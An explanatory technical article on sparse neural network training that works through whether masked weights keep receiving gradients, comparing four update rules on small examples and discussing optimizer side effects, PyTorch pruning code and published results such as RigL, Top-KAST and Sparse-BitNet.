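# Do Masked Weights Keep Receiving Gradients During Sparse Training?

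## What a mask does to a weight and to its gradient

Sparse training means training a neural network while a mask holds most of its weights at zero. The mask often changes during training, and a weight it removes early may prove useful later. In the meantime, the training procedure may freeze the weight, discard it, or keep updating it while the network computes with zero in its place. Whether the weight can return depends on which of these the procedure does.

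A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection in the network. In a linear layer, the basic building block of most networks, each output neuron multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the products. A loss function turns the network's final output into a single number that measures how wrong the output is. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when that weight rises and the others stay put. A gradient step moves every weight a little way against its entry:

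$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Training repeats this on small batches of examples. For each batch, a forward pass computes the output and the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradient.

People train sparse networks mostly to save time and memory. Zeros need little storage, and recent Nvidia chips can multiply matrices with a suitable pattern of zeros twice as fast as full ones (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity*). A newer reason is to make networks easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the circuit for a given task (the smallest set of parts that can perform it) is roughly 16 times smaller in its sparse language models than in dense ones with similar loss.

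### Choosing the mask

A mask $M$ is an array of zeros and ones with the same shape as the weight matrix $W$. The network computes with the product of the two, entry by entry:

$$P = W \odot M$$

The entries of $P$ are the effective weights. A masked weight, also called a pruned weight, has a mask entry of 0, so its effective weight is zero regardless of its value in $W$. The value in $W$ is its stored value, which some authors call a shadow weight. Sparsity is the fraction of weights that are masked, and density is one minus sparsity.

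Most methods in this field choose the mask by magnitude pruning, which keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and masks the rest. Qureshi, Benhidour and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning*, write the rule as a threshold. A mask entry is 1 if $|W_{ij}| \geq \theta$ and 0 otherwise, with $\theta$ set so that the desired fraction of weights falls below it. The rule takes little compute because it uses only the weights. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, object that it also depends on the scale of the weights, which different normalization layers affect differently, so a small weight is not always unimportant.

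Sparse training methods can choose which weights to keep by comparing them across the whole network, as Qureshi and colleagues do, or within each matrix, as Gao and colleagues do in their sparse transformers. N:M sparsity instead compares weights within very small groups, allowing at most N nonzero weights in every M consecutive ones. In *Learning N:M Fine-Grained Structured Sparse Neural Networks From Scratch*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) keep the N weights with the largest magnitude in each group. The 2:4 pattern, with a density of one half, matters most in practice because the hardware supports it. On Nvidia's A100, a block multiplication that takes two cycles with dense weights takes one with 2:4 weights. Allowing zeros anywhere in a matrix permits higher sparsity, but those zeros are much harder to use to speed up computation.

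### Why a masked weight still has a gradient

A linear layer needs three matrix products in each training step. Hu and colleagues write them, for a layer without a mask, as

$$Z = XW^\top, \qquad \nabla_X = \nabla_Z W, \qquad \nabla_W = \nabla_Z^\top X$$

where $X$ holds the input activations, one row per example, and $Z$ holds the outputs. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to its subscript. So the first product gives the layer's output, the second passes the error back to the layer below, and the third gives the gradient for the weights.

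With a mask, $P$ replaces $W$ in the first two products. The third doesn't change, because it contains no weights. Its entry for the connection from input $j$ to neuron $i$ is the error at output $i$ times the activation of input $j$, summed over the batch. Both numbers exist whether or not the connection is active, and they depend on other weights in the network but not on the masked weight's stored value. The result is the dense gradient, which has an entry for every effective weight, including those that are currently zero.

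Wortsman, Farhadi and Rastegari (2019), in *Discovering Neural Wirings*, describe the gradient as flowing "to but not through" an absent connection. The third product gives the masked weight a gradient, but the second product has a zero at that position, so no error passes down through the connection. Updating a masked weight therefore does not change the rest of that step's gradient.

In much existing software, this gradient requires no extra computation. *Model Pruning Enables Efficient Federated Learning on Edge Devices* (2019) explains that PyTorch, a standard library for training networks, first computes the dense gradient and then selects the entries that the sparse pattern needs. *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* (2026) notes that implementations of sparse training still often work this way and only simulate sparsity. Blocking the gradient of a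 masked weight therefore usually discards a value that the software has already computed.

### One neuron worked through

For example, suppose a neuron has weights (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7) under a 2:4 mask. The first and fourth weights are the largest in absolute value, so the mask is (1, 0, 0, 1). The input is (1, 2, −1, 0.5), the target is 1.05 and the loss is half the squared error. The output is 0.9 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the error (output minus target) is −0.5 and the loss is 0.125. Each entry of the dense gradient is this error times the matching input. The gated gradient is the dense gradient multiplied by the mask.

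| Stored value | Mask | Effective weight | Input | Dense gradient | Gated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.7 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The largest entry of the dense gradient belongs to a masked weight. The magnitude rule depends only on a weight's size, so it removed this one for being small even though its input is the strongest of the four.

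The −1 measures the effect on the loss of switching the connection on from zero. Raising the second effective weight from 0 to 0.01 changes the output to 0.57 and lowers the loss by 0.0098, very nearly the 0.01 that the gradient predicts. The same increase in the first weight lowers the loss by only half as much. Like any derivative, this one is local. At 0.25 the second weight would bring the neuron exactly to its target, and any further increase would raise the loss.

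*Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2020) introduces RigL, a method that relies on this reading. Periodically (every 100 steps in most experiments), RigL drops some of the smallest active weights and activates the masked weights with the largest dense gradients, since those should reduce the loss fastest. The newly activated weights start from zero. On an image classifier at 80% sparsity, RigL reached 74.6% accuracy, against 72.9% for an older method that uses the same amount of computation but brings connections back at random. At 90% sparsity, the accuracies were 72.0% and 69.6%. So the gradient at a masked position seems to help identify which connections are worth having.

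The dense gradient does not depend on the masked weight's stored value. The second weight is stored as −0.1, and if the mask switched it back on, the output would drop to 0.35 and the loss would almost double, to 0.245. The derivative with respect to the mask entry describes this change. It equals the dense gradient times the stored value, −1 × −0.1 = +0.1, so its sign is opposite to the dense gradient's. A small positive weight would lower the loss, but restoring the stored negative weight would raise it. Lee and colleagues warn against confusing the two derivatives, since the dense gradient measures the effect of adding to the weight and the mask derivative measures the effect of scaling it. They use the mask derivative before training to score connections and decide which to keep.

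### The chain rule and the mask

The effective weight is the stored value times the mask entry. If the mask stays fixed, the chain rule gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the stored value as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial P_i}\, m_i$$

This is the gated gradient, and it is exact. Changing the stored −0.1 to −0.11 does not change the output, so the true derivative is zero. Hard masking is training in which masked weights get only this gradient and so stop learning.

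But magnitude pruning computes the mask from the weights, so the weights also act on the loss by deciding which of them survive. A full derivative would need a second term for that effect:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial P_i}\, m_i + \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial P_k}\, w_k\, \frac{\partial m_k}{\partial w_i}$$

The last factor is the derivative of a mask entry with respect to a weight. A mask entry is a step function of the weights, so it stays flat at 0 or 1 and then jumps. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, noted that the derivative of a neuron with binary output is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold, so no gradient can flow. Except at ties, the second term therefore vanishes and the gated gradient remains the exact derivative, even when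 the mask depends on the weights.

The exact derivative doesn't show whether swapping one weight for another in the mask is a good idea, because the choice of mask contributes zero to it on both sides of the swap. In the example, raising the second stored value from −0.1 to 0.69 leaves the loss at 0.125. Just past 0.7, the second weight displaces the fourth, and the output jumps to about 2.3 and the loss to about 0.78.

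A method must replace the exact derivative with something else if masked weights are to learn from the loss. *Dynamic Sparse Training* (2020) replaces the step function's slope with an artificial one, which makes the second term nonzero and lets masked weights receive it. The straight-through estimator is simpler and more common. It ignores the mask in the backward pass and applies the dense gradient to every stored value.

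### Adam and weight decay

So far the update has been a plain gradient step. Large models mostly train with the Adam optimizer, introduced by Kingma and Ba (2014), or a close relative. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the gradient's square, called moments. This $m$ is different from the mask entry above.

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

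$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The usual settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Because the update divides by the typical size of the gradient, multiplying all of a weight's gradients by ten barely changes its steps, and $\alpha$ roughly bounds the size of each step.

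Under Adam, a masked weight can keep changing after the mask sets its gradient to zero, because $m$ still holds the average of earlier gradients and shrinks by only a tenth per step. If the weight had a steady gradient before it was masked, its stored value will drift by about nine more learning rates before it stops. Qureshi and colleagues guard against this in each step by masking the weights before the forward pass, then the gradient, then the weights again after the optimizer updates them. They call the final masking critical with momentum-based optimizers.

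Weight decay is a second source of movement, since it shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step to discourage large weights. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the way decay is applied matters with Adam, because Adam rescales any decay that is added to the gradient. Their optimizer, AdamW, applies the decay to the weights separately, so it acts even where the gradient is zero. At a decay of 0.01% per step, a masked weight with a stored value of −0.1 and no gradient would reach about −0.037 after 10,000 steps.

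### Four separate choices

"Do masked weights keep training?" thus breaks up into four questions, and a designer can answer each without settling the others.

1. Does the gradient reach a masked weight? *Sparse-BitNet* (2026), a study of language models whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1 in the forward pass, sends the dense gradient to every stored weight. RigL computes it only now and then, to choose which connections to activate, and never trains a masked weight with it.

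2. Is its value kept? *Dynamic Model Pruning with Feedback* (2020) maintains a full set of stored values, computes the gradient at the pruned network and applies it to the full set. Qureshi and colleagues overwrite masked weights with zero. A weight can also receive a gradient and lose its value all the same, which is what happens in the transformers of Gao and colleagues, where each step ends by zeroing all but the largest weights.

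3. Are its moments kept? Gao and colleagues keep them for all weights, masked or not. Under a gated gradient they fade instead, $m$ within a few dozen steps and $v$ over several thousand. A weight that returns after both have faded can make an unusually large first move. Kingma and Ba give the bound for a gradient that has been zero at every earlier step, and at the usual settings it comes to about 3.2 times the learning rate.

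4. How often does the procedure recompute the mask? *Sparse-BitNet* does so at every step, and Qureshi and colleagues once per epoch (a full pass over the training data) while they are pruning, with a rule that no weight may come back. *Compression Trinity* (2026) describes a method that draws the mask at random before training and never changes it. In those last two designs a masked weight has no route back to the output, so the other three questions have no bearing on the finished network. They begin to matter once re-entry, the return of a masked weight to the active set, is possible.

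## Four ways to update masked weights, compared on one example

If a masked weight can return, the two choices that matter most are whether the gradient reaches it and whether its value is kept. These choices give four update rules. In the versions below, each step chooses the mask by magnitude and then takes a plain gradient step, with no momentum or weight decay. In the formulas, $w$ holds the stored values, $m$ is the mask, $\alpha$ is the learning rate (`lr` in the code), and $g$ is the dense gradient, evaluated at the effective weights $w \odot m$.

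### The rules

Rule (a), gating with zeroing, gives a masked weight no gradient and overwrites its value with zero.

$$w \leftarrow m \odot (w - \alpha g)$$

```
m = keep_largest(w)
w = m * w                  # masked values are lost
g = dense_gradient(w)
w = w - lr * m * g
```

Rule (b), gating with storage, also blocks the gradient but leaves the masked weight's value in memory.

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,(m \odot g)$$

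```
m = keep_largest(w)
g = dense_gradient(m * w)
w = w - lr * m * g
```

Rule (c), the straight-through rule, differs from (b) by a single factor. It drops the mask from the update, so every stored value moves.

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha g$$

```
m = keep_largest(w)
g = dense_gradient(m * w)
w = w - lr * g
```

Rule (d), zeroing after every step, updates all weights and then applies the operator $H_k$, which keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero.

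$$w \leftarrow H_k(w - \alpha g)$$

```
g = dense_gradient(w)      # w is already sparse
w = w - lr * g
w = keep_largest(w) * w    # all other values are lost
```

Gao and colleagues train their sparse transformers with an Adam version of rule (d). SR-STE, the method of Zhou and colleagues, is rule (c) with an extra decay on the masked weights.

The other two choices, about Adam's moments and the timing of the mask, remain partly open under each rule:

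| Rule | Gradient reaches a masked weight? | Value kept? | Adam moments of a masked weight | Effect of recomputing the mask by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) gating with zeroing | No | No | Fade | Cannot bring the weight back |
| (b) gating with storage | No | Yes | Fade | Brings it back if active weights shrink below it |
| (c) straight-through | Yes | Yes | Stay current | Brings it back once its stored value is large enough |
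| (d) zeroing after every step | Yes | No | Stay current, unless the designer clears them | Brings it back if a single update is large enough |

### A mask that starts on the wrong weight

A loss with two weights is enough to separate the rules. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the effective weights, and let the mask keep only one of them:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}p_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_2 - 1)^2$$

The first weight should be 0 and the second should be 1. A network that keeps only the second weight can reach a loss of 0, while one that keeps only the first can't get below 0.5, because the second term of the loss stays at that value.

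Training starts from stored values of (0.5, 0.4) with a learning rate of 0.1. Magnitude pruning keeps the first weight, which is the wrong one. The loss is 0.625 and the dense gradient is $(p_1, p_2 - 1)$, or (0.5, −1). Rules (a) and (d) do not store masked values, so they first replace 0.4 with zero. Under all four rules, the first weight shrinks by 10% at every step while it is active.

The table gives the stored values after each step, followed by the loss under the new mask.

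| Step | (a) gating with zeroing | (b) gating with storage | (c) straight-through | (d) zeroing after every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0): 0.625 | (0.5, 0.4): 0.625 | (0.5, 0.4): 0.625 | (0.5, 0): 0.625 |
| 1 | (0.45, 0): 0.601 | (0.45, 0.4): 0.601 | (0.45, 0.5): 0.125 | (0.45, 0): 0.601 |
| 2 | (0.405, 0): 0.582 | (0.405, 0.4): 0.582 | (0.45, 0.55): 0.101 | (0.405, 0): 0.582 |
| 3 | (0.365, 0): 0.566 | (0.365, 0.4): 0.180 | (0.45, 0.595): 0.082 | (0.365, 0): 0.566 |
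| 15 | (0.103, 0): 0.505 | (0.365, 0.831): 0.014 | (0.45, 0.886): 0.007 | (0.103, 0): 0.505 |
| 16 | (0.093, 0): 0.504 | (0.365, 0.847): 0.012 | (0.45, 0.897): 0.005 | (0, 0.1): 0.405 |
| 30 | (0.021, 0): 0.500 | (0.365, 0.965): 0.001 | (0.45, 0.976): 0.000 | (0, 0.794): 0.021 |

Under gating with zeroing, the second weight never becomes active. The first weight becomes almost useless but stays active because its size, 0.021, is still larger than the second weight's size, 0. The dense gradient at the second weight is −1 throughout, but the rule discards it at every step. RigL also starts returning weights from zero, but it avoids this problem by choosing them by gradient instead of size.

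Under gating with storage, the second weight is unmasked after step 3, only because the first weight has shrunk to 0.3645 while the second's stored value is still 0.4. This is partly luck, because if the first weight's best value were 0.45 instead of 0, it would settle there and the second would stay masked permanently, even though the second would still be the better one to keep.

The straight-through rule makes the swap after one step, since the dense gradient raises the second stored value to 0.5 while the first falls to 0.45. The first weight's effective value is now 0, the value that minimizes the loss, so its dense gradient is zero and its stored value stays at 0.45.

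Zeroing after every step uses the same gradient but takes 16 steps to activate the second weight. Each update proposes 0.1 for that weight, and for 15 steps the first weight is larger, so the rule resets the second to zero. At step 16 the proposals are 0.0927 and 0.1, so the second weight is kept. The 15 discarded updates add up to 1.5, more than the weight needed. Under plain gradient steps, a masked weight returns only if the learning rate times its gradient exceeds the smallest active weight in a single step. A weak but steady gradient may therefore never reactivate the weight, while under the straight-through rule its updates would accumulate.

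Storing a value can also do harm if the value is wrong. Suppose the second weight starts at −0.4 instead of 0.4. Gating with storage again activates it after step 3, but with the wrong sign, and the loss jumps from 0.566 to 0.98. One update moves the weight to −0.26, which is smaller in size than the first weight, so the mask switches back. The second weight becomes active three more times before it stays active, at step 34. The straight-through rule moves the stored value through zero while the weight is masked. By step 7 the stored value has the correct sign, at +0.3, and overtakes the first weight in size.

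The gap between rules (b) and (c) also appears in real networks. Wortsman and colleagues trained a small image classifier with the straight-through rule, then again without updating the masked connections. In the second case, a masked connection could return only when an active one shrank below it, as in rule (b). Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, was 89.7% with the updates and 86.7% without them. A similar network with a fixed random mask got 87.2%, so reselecting weights by their old stored values was no better than leaving the mask alone. These networks started sparse, from random weights, so without updates, a connection that had never been active kept its random starting value.

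### Where the rules come from

Zeroing after every step is the oldest of the four and comes from signal processing. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing*, study how to recover a signal $y$ with at most $s$ nonzero entries from a small number of linear measurements, $x = \Phi y$ plus noise. The algorithm starts from zero and repeats

$$y \leftarrow H_s\big(y + \Phi^\top(x - \Phi y)\big)$$

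The term added to $y$ is the negative gradient of half the squared measurement error, so this is rule (d) with a learning rate of 1. Blumensath and Davies prove that for an exactly sparse signal, the error after $k$ steps is at most $2^{-k}$ times the length of the signal vector plus four times the length of the noise vector. The proof requires $\Phi$ to nearly preserve the length of every vector with up to $3s$ nonzero entries.

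The two-weight example is the easiest possible case of this problem, with $\Phi$ equal to the identity matrix and $x = (0, 1)$. With a learning rate of 1, rule (d) reaches the exact answer in one step, even from the wrong mask. With any learning rate below one third, the first step leaves the mask unchanged, so the 16-step wait comes from the small learning rate. Neural networks usually need small learning rates, and their losses don't generally meet the condition in the proof, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them.

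The straight-through estimator was first used for neurons rather than weights. Bengio and colleagues wanted to train neurons with random binary outputs, which could save computation by switching off large parts of a network. One of the four solutions they compare uses the gradient with respect to the neuron's output, unchanged, as the gradient with respect to the input of the sigmoid that sets the neuron's firing probability. They call this heuristic "straight-through".

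Guo, Yao and Chen (2016), in *Dynamic Network Surgery for Efficient DNNs*, apply the same kind of update to weight masks, although they motivate it by Lagrange multipliers and gradient descent. They were responding to a 2015 method by Han and colleagues that removes small weights from a trained network and retrains the rest. That method cannot restore a connection removed by mistake, and a connection's importance can change sharply once others are gone. Guo and colleagues therefore update every weight, including those whose mask entry is zero, with the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight's effective value. They call the return of a masked weight "splicing".

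Their method cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million parameters to 3.45 million, and the error rate fell slightly, from 43.42% to 43.09%. This took 700,000 training iterations, whereas the earlier method needed more than 4.8 million to make the network nine times smaller. The two procedures also differ in ways other than how they treat masked weights, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from splicing. A toy network trained on a noisy version of the exclusive-or problem gives more direct evidence that re-entry happens, because the method masked some of the final network's connections early and later restored them.

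Guo and colleagues also limited how often the mask could change. They used two thresholds with a small gap between them, and a weight whose size fell inside the gap kept its current mask entry. At each step, they updated the mask only with some probability, which fell as training went on.

Gating became common through gradual pruning. Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, add a mask variable to each layer in TensorFlow, a software library for training networks. The gradient passes through the mask, so masked weights get no update. The paper doesn't state whether they keep their values, but a mask held separately from the weights suggests rule (b). The procedure recomputes the mask every 100 to 1,000 steps while sparsity rises from $s_i$ (usually zero) to its target $s_f$, and then fixes it:

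$$\text{sparsity}(u) = s_f - (1-u)^3\,(s_f - s_i)$$

Here $u$ is the completed fraction of the pruning schedule, from 0 when pruning starts to 1 at the last mask update. If sparsity starts at zero, it reaches seven eighths of its target halfway through the schedule, so most of the removal happens early, when many weights are redundant.

Gating worked well in this setting. MobileNet, a compact image classifier, reached 61.8% accuracy when pruned to 90% sparsity, compared with 50.6% for a smaller dense version with the same number of nonzero weights. Zhu and Gupta begin pruning only after several epochs of dense training or from a fully trained model. By then a weight's size partly indicates how useful it is, which probably makes gating less harmful than in the randomly initialized networks of Wortsman and colleagues.

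Wortsman and colleagues train networks that are sparse from the first step, using an update they show is equivalent to a straight-through estimator. When a masked connection overtakes an active one into the same neuron, the masked weight has usually grown because its input points in the direction that would reduce the loss, while the active weight has shrunk or grown less. They prove that, for a small enough learning rate, swapping the two connections moves the neuron's input in a direction closer to steepest descent than keeping the old connection would. They conclude that the swap lowers the loss on that batch.

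The two-weight example fits this argument, but the conclusion does not always hold. A swap replaces one weight with another of about the same size, so it can change the active weights a lot even if the learning rate is tiny. Suppose we use the straight-through rule under a 2:4 mask to train the neuron with stored values (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7), input (1, 2, −1, 0.5) and target 1.05. At a learning rate of 0.1, the loss falls from 0.125 to 0.005 in 12 steps. At step 13 the second weight overtakes the fourth in magnitude, and because its input is four times as strong, the output overshoots and the loss jumps to 0.84. The gradient was correct that a small increase in the second weight's contribution would reduce the loss, but the mask switched on the whole weight at once. Much smaller steps barely reduce the jump.

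### Why a frozen weight can still move

Adam is not the only optimizer that can move a masked weight after its gradient stops. The documentation page PyTorch's *SGD* gives the order of operations for stochastic gradient descent, the plain method with optional momentum. With the default settings for its other options, the optimizer computes

$$g \leftarrow g + \lambda w, \qquad b \leftarrow \mu b + g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \alpha b$$

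where $\lambda$ is the weight decay, $\mu$ is the momentum factor and $b$ is a buffer that accumulates past gradients. Setting $g$ to zero beforehand removes neither $\lambda w$ nor the contents of $b$.

With $\mu = 0.9$, if a weight's gradient was steady until the mask blocked it, the weight then moves a further 90 times the length of a single plain gradient step.

Weight decay works more slowly but does not stop. In the forum thread *How to freeze or fix the specific(subset, partial) weight in convolution filter*, a PyTorch user zeroed the gradients of some weights but found that they kept changing under an optimizer with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. Turning off momentum was not enough, and the weights stayed fixed only after the user turned off weight decay as well. Active weights decay too, but the loss can push them back up. Over a long run, the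 stored values shrink towards zero, so rule (b) behaves more and more like rule (a).

PyTorch's optimizers skip a parameter if its gradient is missing (`None`), but not if it is zero. That doesn't help with an ordinary mask, because a parameter is a whole array of weights, and its gradient is either present or missing for the entire array. The advice in the thread is to restore the frozen values explicitly. For rule (b), the program can save the masked values before the optimizer step and write them back afterwards. For rule (a), it only needs to multiply by the mask again after the step, as Qureshi and colleagues do.

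Another thread, *How to prune weights in PyTorch*, shows what happens without that last multiplication. A user set the small weights of a trained network to zero and blocked their gradients, but under Adam the weights became nonzero again. The program had no mask in the forward pass, so the network used these weights again. Switching to the RMSprop optimizer, which has no momentum by default, solved the problem. A second participant suggested zeroing the pruned weights after each step, which works with any optimizer.

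Deleting some gradients after the backward pass leaves the gradients of earlier layers correct, provided the masked weights were zero in the forward pass, because no error passes through a zero connection. That participant had also worried that the earlier layers' gradients would be wrong.

PyTorch's pruning module avoids the revival problem by keeping the stored weights separate from the effective ones. Paganini's *Pruning Tutorial* shows that pruning a layer renames its weights `weight_orig` and adds a mask called `weight_mask`. Before each forward pass, the module multiplies the two and puts the result in `weight`, which the layer uses. The optimizer trains `weight_orig`. Because backpropagation passes through this multiplication, the gradient for `weight_orig` is also multiplied by the mask, which makes it zero for masked weights. Momentum and weight decay can still change a masked weight's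 stored value, but its effective value stays zero.

Although this looks like rule (b), the built-in methods never unmask a weight. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.prune*, a second round of magnitude pruning on the same layer prunes only entries that are still active. By default it ranks them by their effective values, `weight`, so the stored values of masked weights have no effect. The `remove` function then makes the zeros permanent and discards the stored values. In the two-weight example, PyTorch would keep the 0.4 in memory but never use it, and the loss would go no lower than under rule (a). To let weights return, a designer has to write code that recomputes the whole mask from `weight_orig`.

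Other software discards the values of masked weights directly. The PyTorch interface from the AI chip maker Cerebras multiplies the weights by the mask in place before the forward pass, and multiplies the gradients by the mask after the backward pass. This is rule (a), so a weight that returns to the active set restarts from zero.

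## What happens when gradients to masked weights are blocked

The argument for sending gradients to masked weights begins with the early masks, which are based on poor evidence because the weights are still close to their random starting values. A masked weight that gets no gradient stops learning, so its size remains a poor guide to its usefulness. A useful weight masked early will therefore tend to stay masked, and the finished network will be worse. This happened in the two-weight example under gating, and the small CIFAR-10 classifier of Wortsman and colleagues also did worse without the updates. But each step of the argument depends on the training set-up, and at very high sparsity some of the evidence favors blocking the gradients.

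### How bad are early masks?

Evci and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 95% of its weights masked, on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. A fixed random mask gave 59.5% accuracy. A fixed mask that SNIP chose before training gave 57.8%, so choosing weights by the evidence available at that stage was no better than choosing them at random. Accuracy rose to 64.4% when the mask could change and connections returned at random, and to 67.5% when RigL used gradients to choose which connections to restore.

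So early masks are poor, and correcting them adds several points. But none of these methods trains a weight while it is masked. RigL's eight-point gain over the fixed random mask came from letting masked weights return and occasionally checking the dense gradient.

A poor mask also accounts for only part of the performance lost in sparse training. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports an experiment that rules out early mistakes in the mask. It took the final masks of ResNet-50 and Transformer networks sparsified by gradual pruning and trained new networks with those masks from the first step. The new networks never matched the originals, even with twice as many steps, and the gap grew with sparsity. Starting dense seems to give a network better weight values as well as a better mask, and the argument about freezing covers only the mask.

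### What freezing does to the stored values

The second step of the argument holds almost exactly under gating with storage, because a masked weight normally can't become active until an active one shrinks. In *Top-KAST*, Jayakumar, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) warn of a "rich-get-richer" phenomenon, in which the weights that happen to be active at the start get the updates and the others may never grow enough to displace them.

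Top-KAST is a compromise between gating and the straight-through rule. The forward pass uses the largest weights, and the gradient updates both these and the next largest group, which are the masked weights closest to returning. All other weights stay frozen. Top-KAST penalizes the size of only the weights it updates, so that they shrink and a frozen weight can overtake them without changing.

On ResNet-50, Top-KAST performed about as well as RigL for the same amount of computation, and better at 98% and 99% sparsity. Jayakumar and colleagues also tried choosing the extra weights at random instead of by size, which worked much better at 90% sparsity and much worse above it. So it matters which masked weights get a gradient, and at extreme sparsity the useful ones seem to be those already near the threshold.

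Freezing also changes the distribution of stored values. *Weight Pruning via Adaptive Sparsity Loss* (Retsinas, Goumas and colleagues, 2020) sets each layer's threshold with a formula that assumes the weights follow a bell curve. For a target of 85% sparsity, the formula masks every weight within about 1.44 standard deviations of zero. The network ended at 85.6% sparsity with the straight-through rule. Without it, sparsity reached 93.2%, leaving fewer than half the intended number of active weights.

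Retsinas and colleagues trace the error to the shape of the weight distribution. When masked weights get no gradient, they stay in a lump around zero while the active weights form separate clusters on either side, so the formula, which assumes a bell curve, no longer masks the right fraction. This ablation measures sparsity, not accuracy. A rule that keeps a fixed number of weights can't miss its target in this way, so the result supports using dense gradients with this kind of threshold, but not with magnitude pruning in general.

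### The Sparse-BitNet ablation

*Sparse-BitNet* (March 2026) tests the argument most directly. It trained a language model with the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights, from scratch on about 50 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text. A 6:8 mask kept the six largest weights in every group of eight.

Two of the runs had the same forward pass, data and AdamW settings. One used the straight-through rule and the other gating with storage.

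Blocking gradients to the masked weights made the model worse, as measured by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better). The run with dense gradients finished at 26.31. The paper plots the blocked run as a curve that ends higher but doesn't give its final perplexity. The same model without a mask reached 25.99, so with dense gradients the mask raised perplexity by only 0.32.

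Blocking also kept the flip rate (the fraction of mask entries that change in one step) much lower throughout training. With dense gradients, the flip rate was substantial early on and then fell smoothly as the mask settled. *Sparse-BitNet* interprets the low rate under blocking as premature freezing, which the argument predicts.

Two more variants give reason for some caution about that interpretation. One applied the mask before rounding the weights to −1, 0 or 1, instead of after. It also had a lower flip rate and worse perplexity than the baseline, although it changed the order of operations, not the gradient rule. The other chose the mask from the rounded weights, many of which have the same magnitude. Its flip rate was high and erratic early in training, and its perplexity was 32.23, far worse than the baseline. So blocked gradients are not the only cause of a low flip rate, and a high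 flip rate does not necessarily indicate useful exploration.

A separate set of runs varied when sparse training began. Each run first trained without a mask, then switched to 6:8 sparsity for the remaining steps. The total number of steps was the same in every run.

| Share of steps trained with the mask | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 25% | 27.48 |
| 50% | 27.39 |
| 75% | 26.71 |
| 100% | 26.31 |

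The best run was sparse from the first step. If poor early masks did lasting damage, delaying sparsity should have helped, because a partly trained network gives better evidence about which weights to keep. An early mask seems to do little harm when masked weights keep learning, since the mask can still change.

But a late switch gives the network less time to adapt, and these runs imposed the whole mask at once. The learning rate may also already be falling, and Zhu and Gupta observed that networks recover poorly from pruning when it is very small. None of these runs combined a late switch with blocked gradients, so they don't show whether blocking would do less harm after a period of dense training.

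The blocking experiment covers one model size and 25% sparsity, and the paper does not report how much results vary between repeated runs. The result may also depend on BitNet's three-valued weights. In a larger BitNet model trained without a mask, rounding set about 42% of the weights to zero, or more than three in every eight. A 6:8 mask removes the two smallest of every eight weights, so it probably removes mostly weights that rounding would have set to zero. In ordinary 16-bit models of the same size, a 6:8 mask raised perplexity by 1.20, compared with 0.32 in BitNet. Blocking gradients might therefore have a different effect in 16-bit models, but the paper did not test this.

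*Sparse-BitNet* also contrasts its dense gradients with methods that gate them, and mistakenly cites Zhou and colleagues as an example. Their method is a form of the straight-through rule, so the ablation's evidence against gating does not apply to it.

### Error feedback

An older case for dense gradients comes from *Dynamic Model Pruning with Feedback*, which introduces a method called DPF. DPF is the straight-through rule with a mask that it recomputes every 16 steps, while sparsity rises along Zhu and Gupta's schedule. The paper justifies the rule by treating pruning as an error that later steps can correct. If $e$ is the difference between the effective and the stored weights, the update becomes

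$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\, g(w + e), \qquad e = m \odot w - w$$

Each step computes the gradient with the pruning error included and applies the correction to the full stored values. If the mask removes an important weight too early, the corrections can accumulate until the weight returns.

The paper also proves a convergence result for smooth losses with bounded gradients. For a pruned network picked at random from $T$ steps of training, and leaving out constants, the expected squared length of the dense gradient is at most of the order

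$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert w - m \odot w \rVert^2$$

The first term disappears with longer training. The second term, which may not, is the sum of the masked weights' squared stored values, averaged over training. When both terms are small, no masked weight has a large gradient, so switching one on by a small amount would gain little. Gating doesn't guarantee this, because it only drives the gradients of active weights towards zero.

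The guarantee is weakest when sparsity is highest, because more of the stored weight is then masked. The paper compares its bounds for DPF with those for pruning a dense network once at the end of training, and DPF's are slightly better. It does not compare them with bounds for gating.

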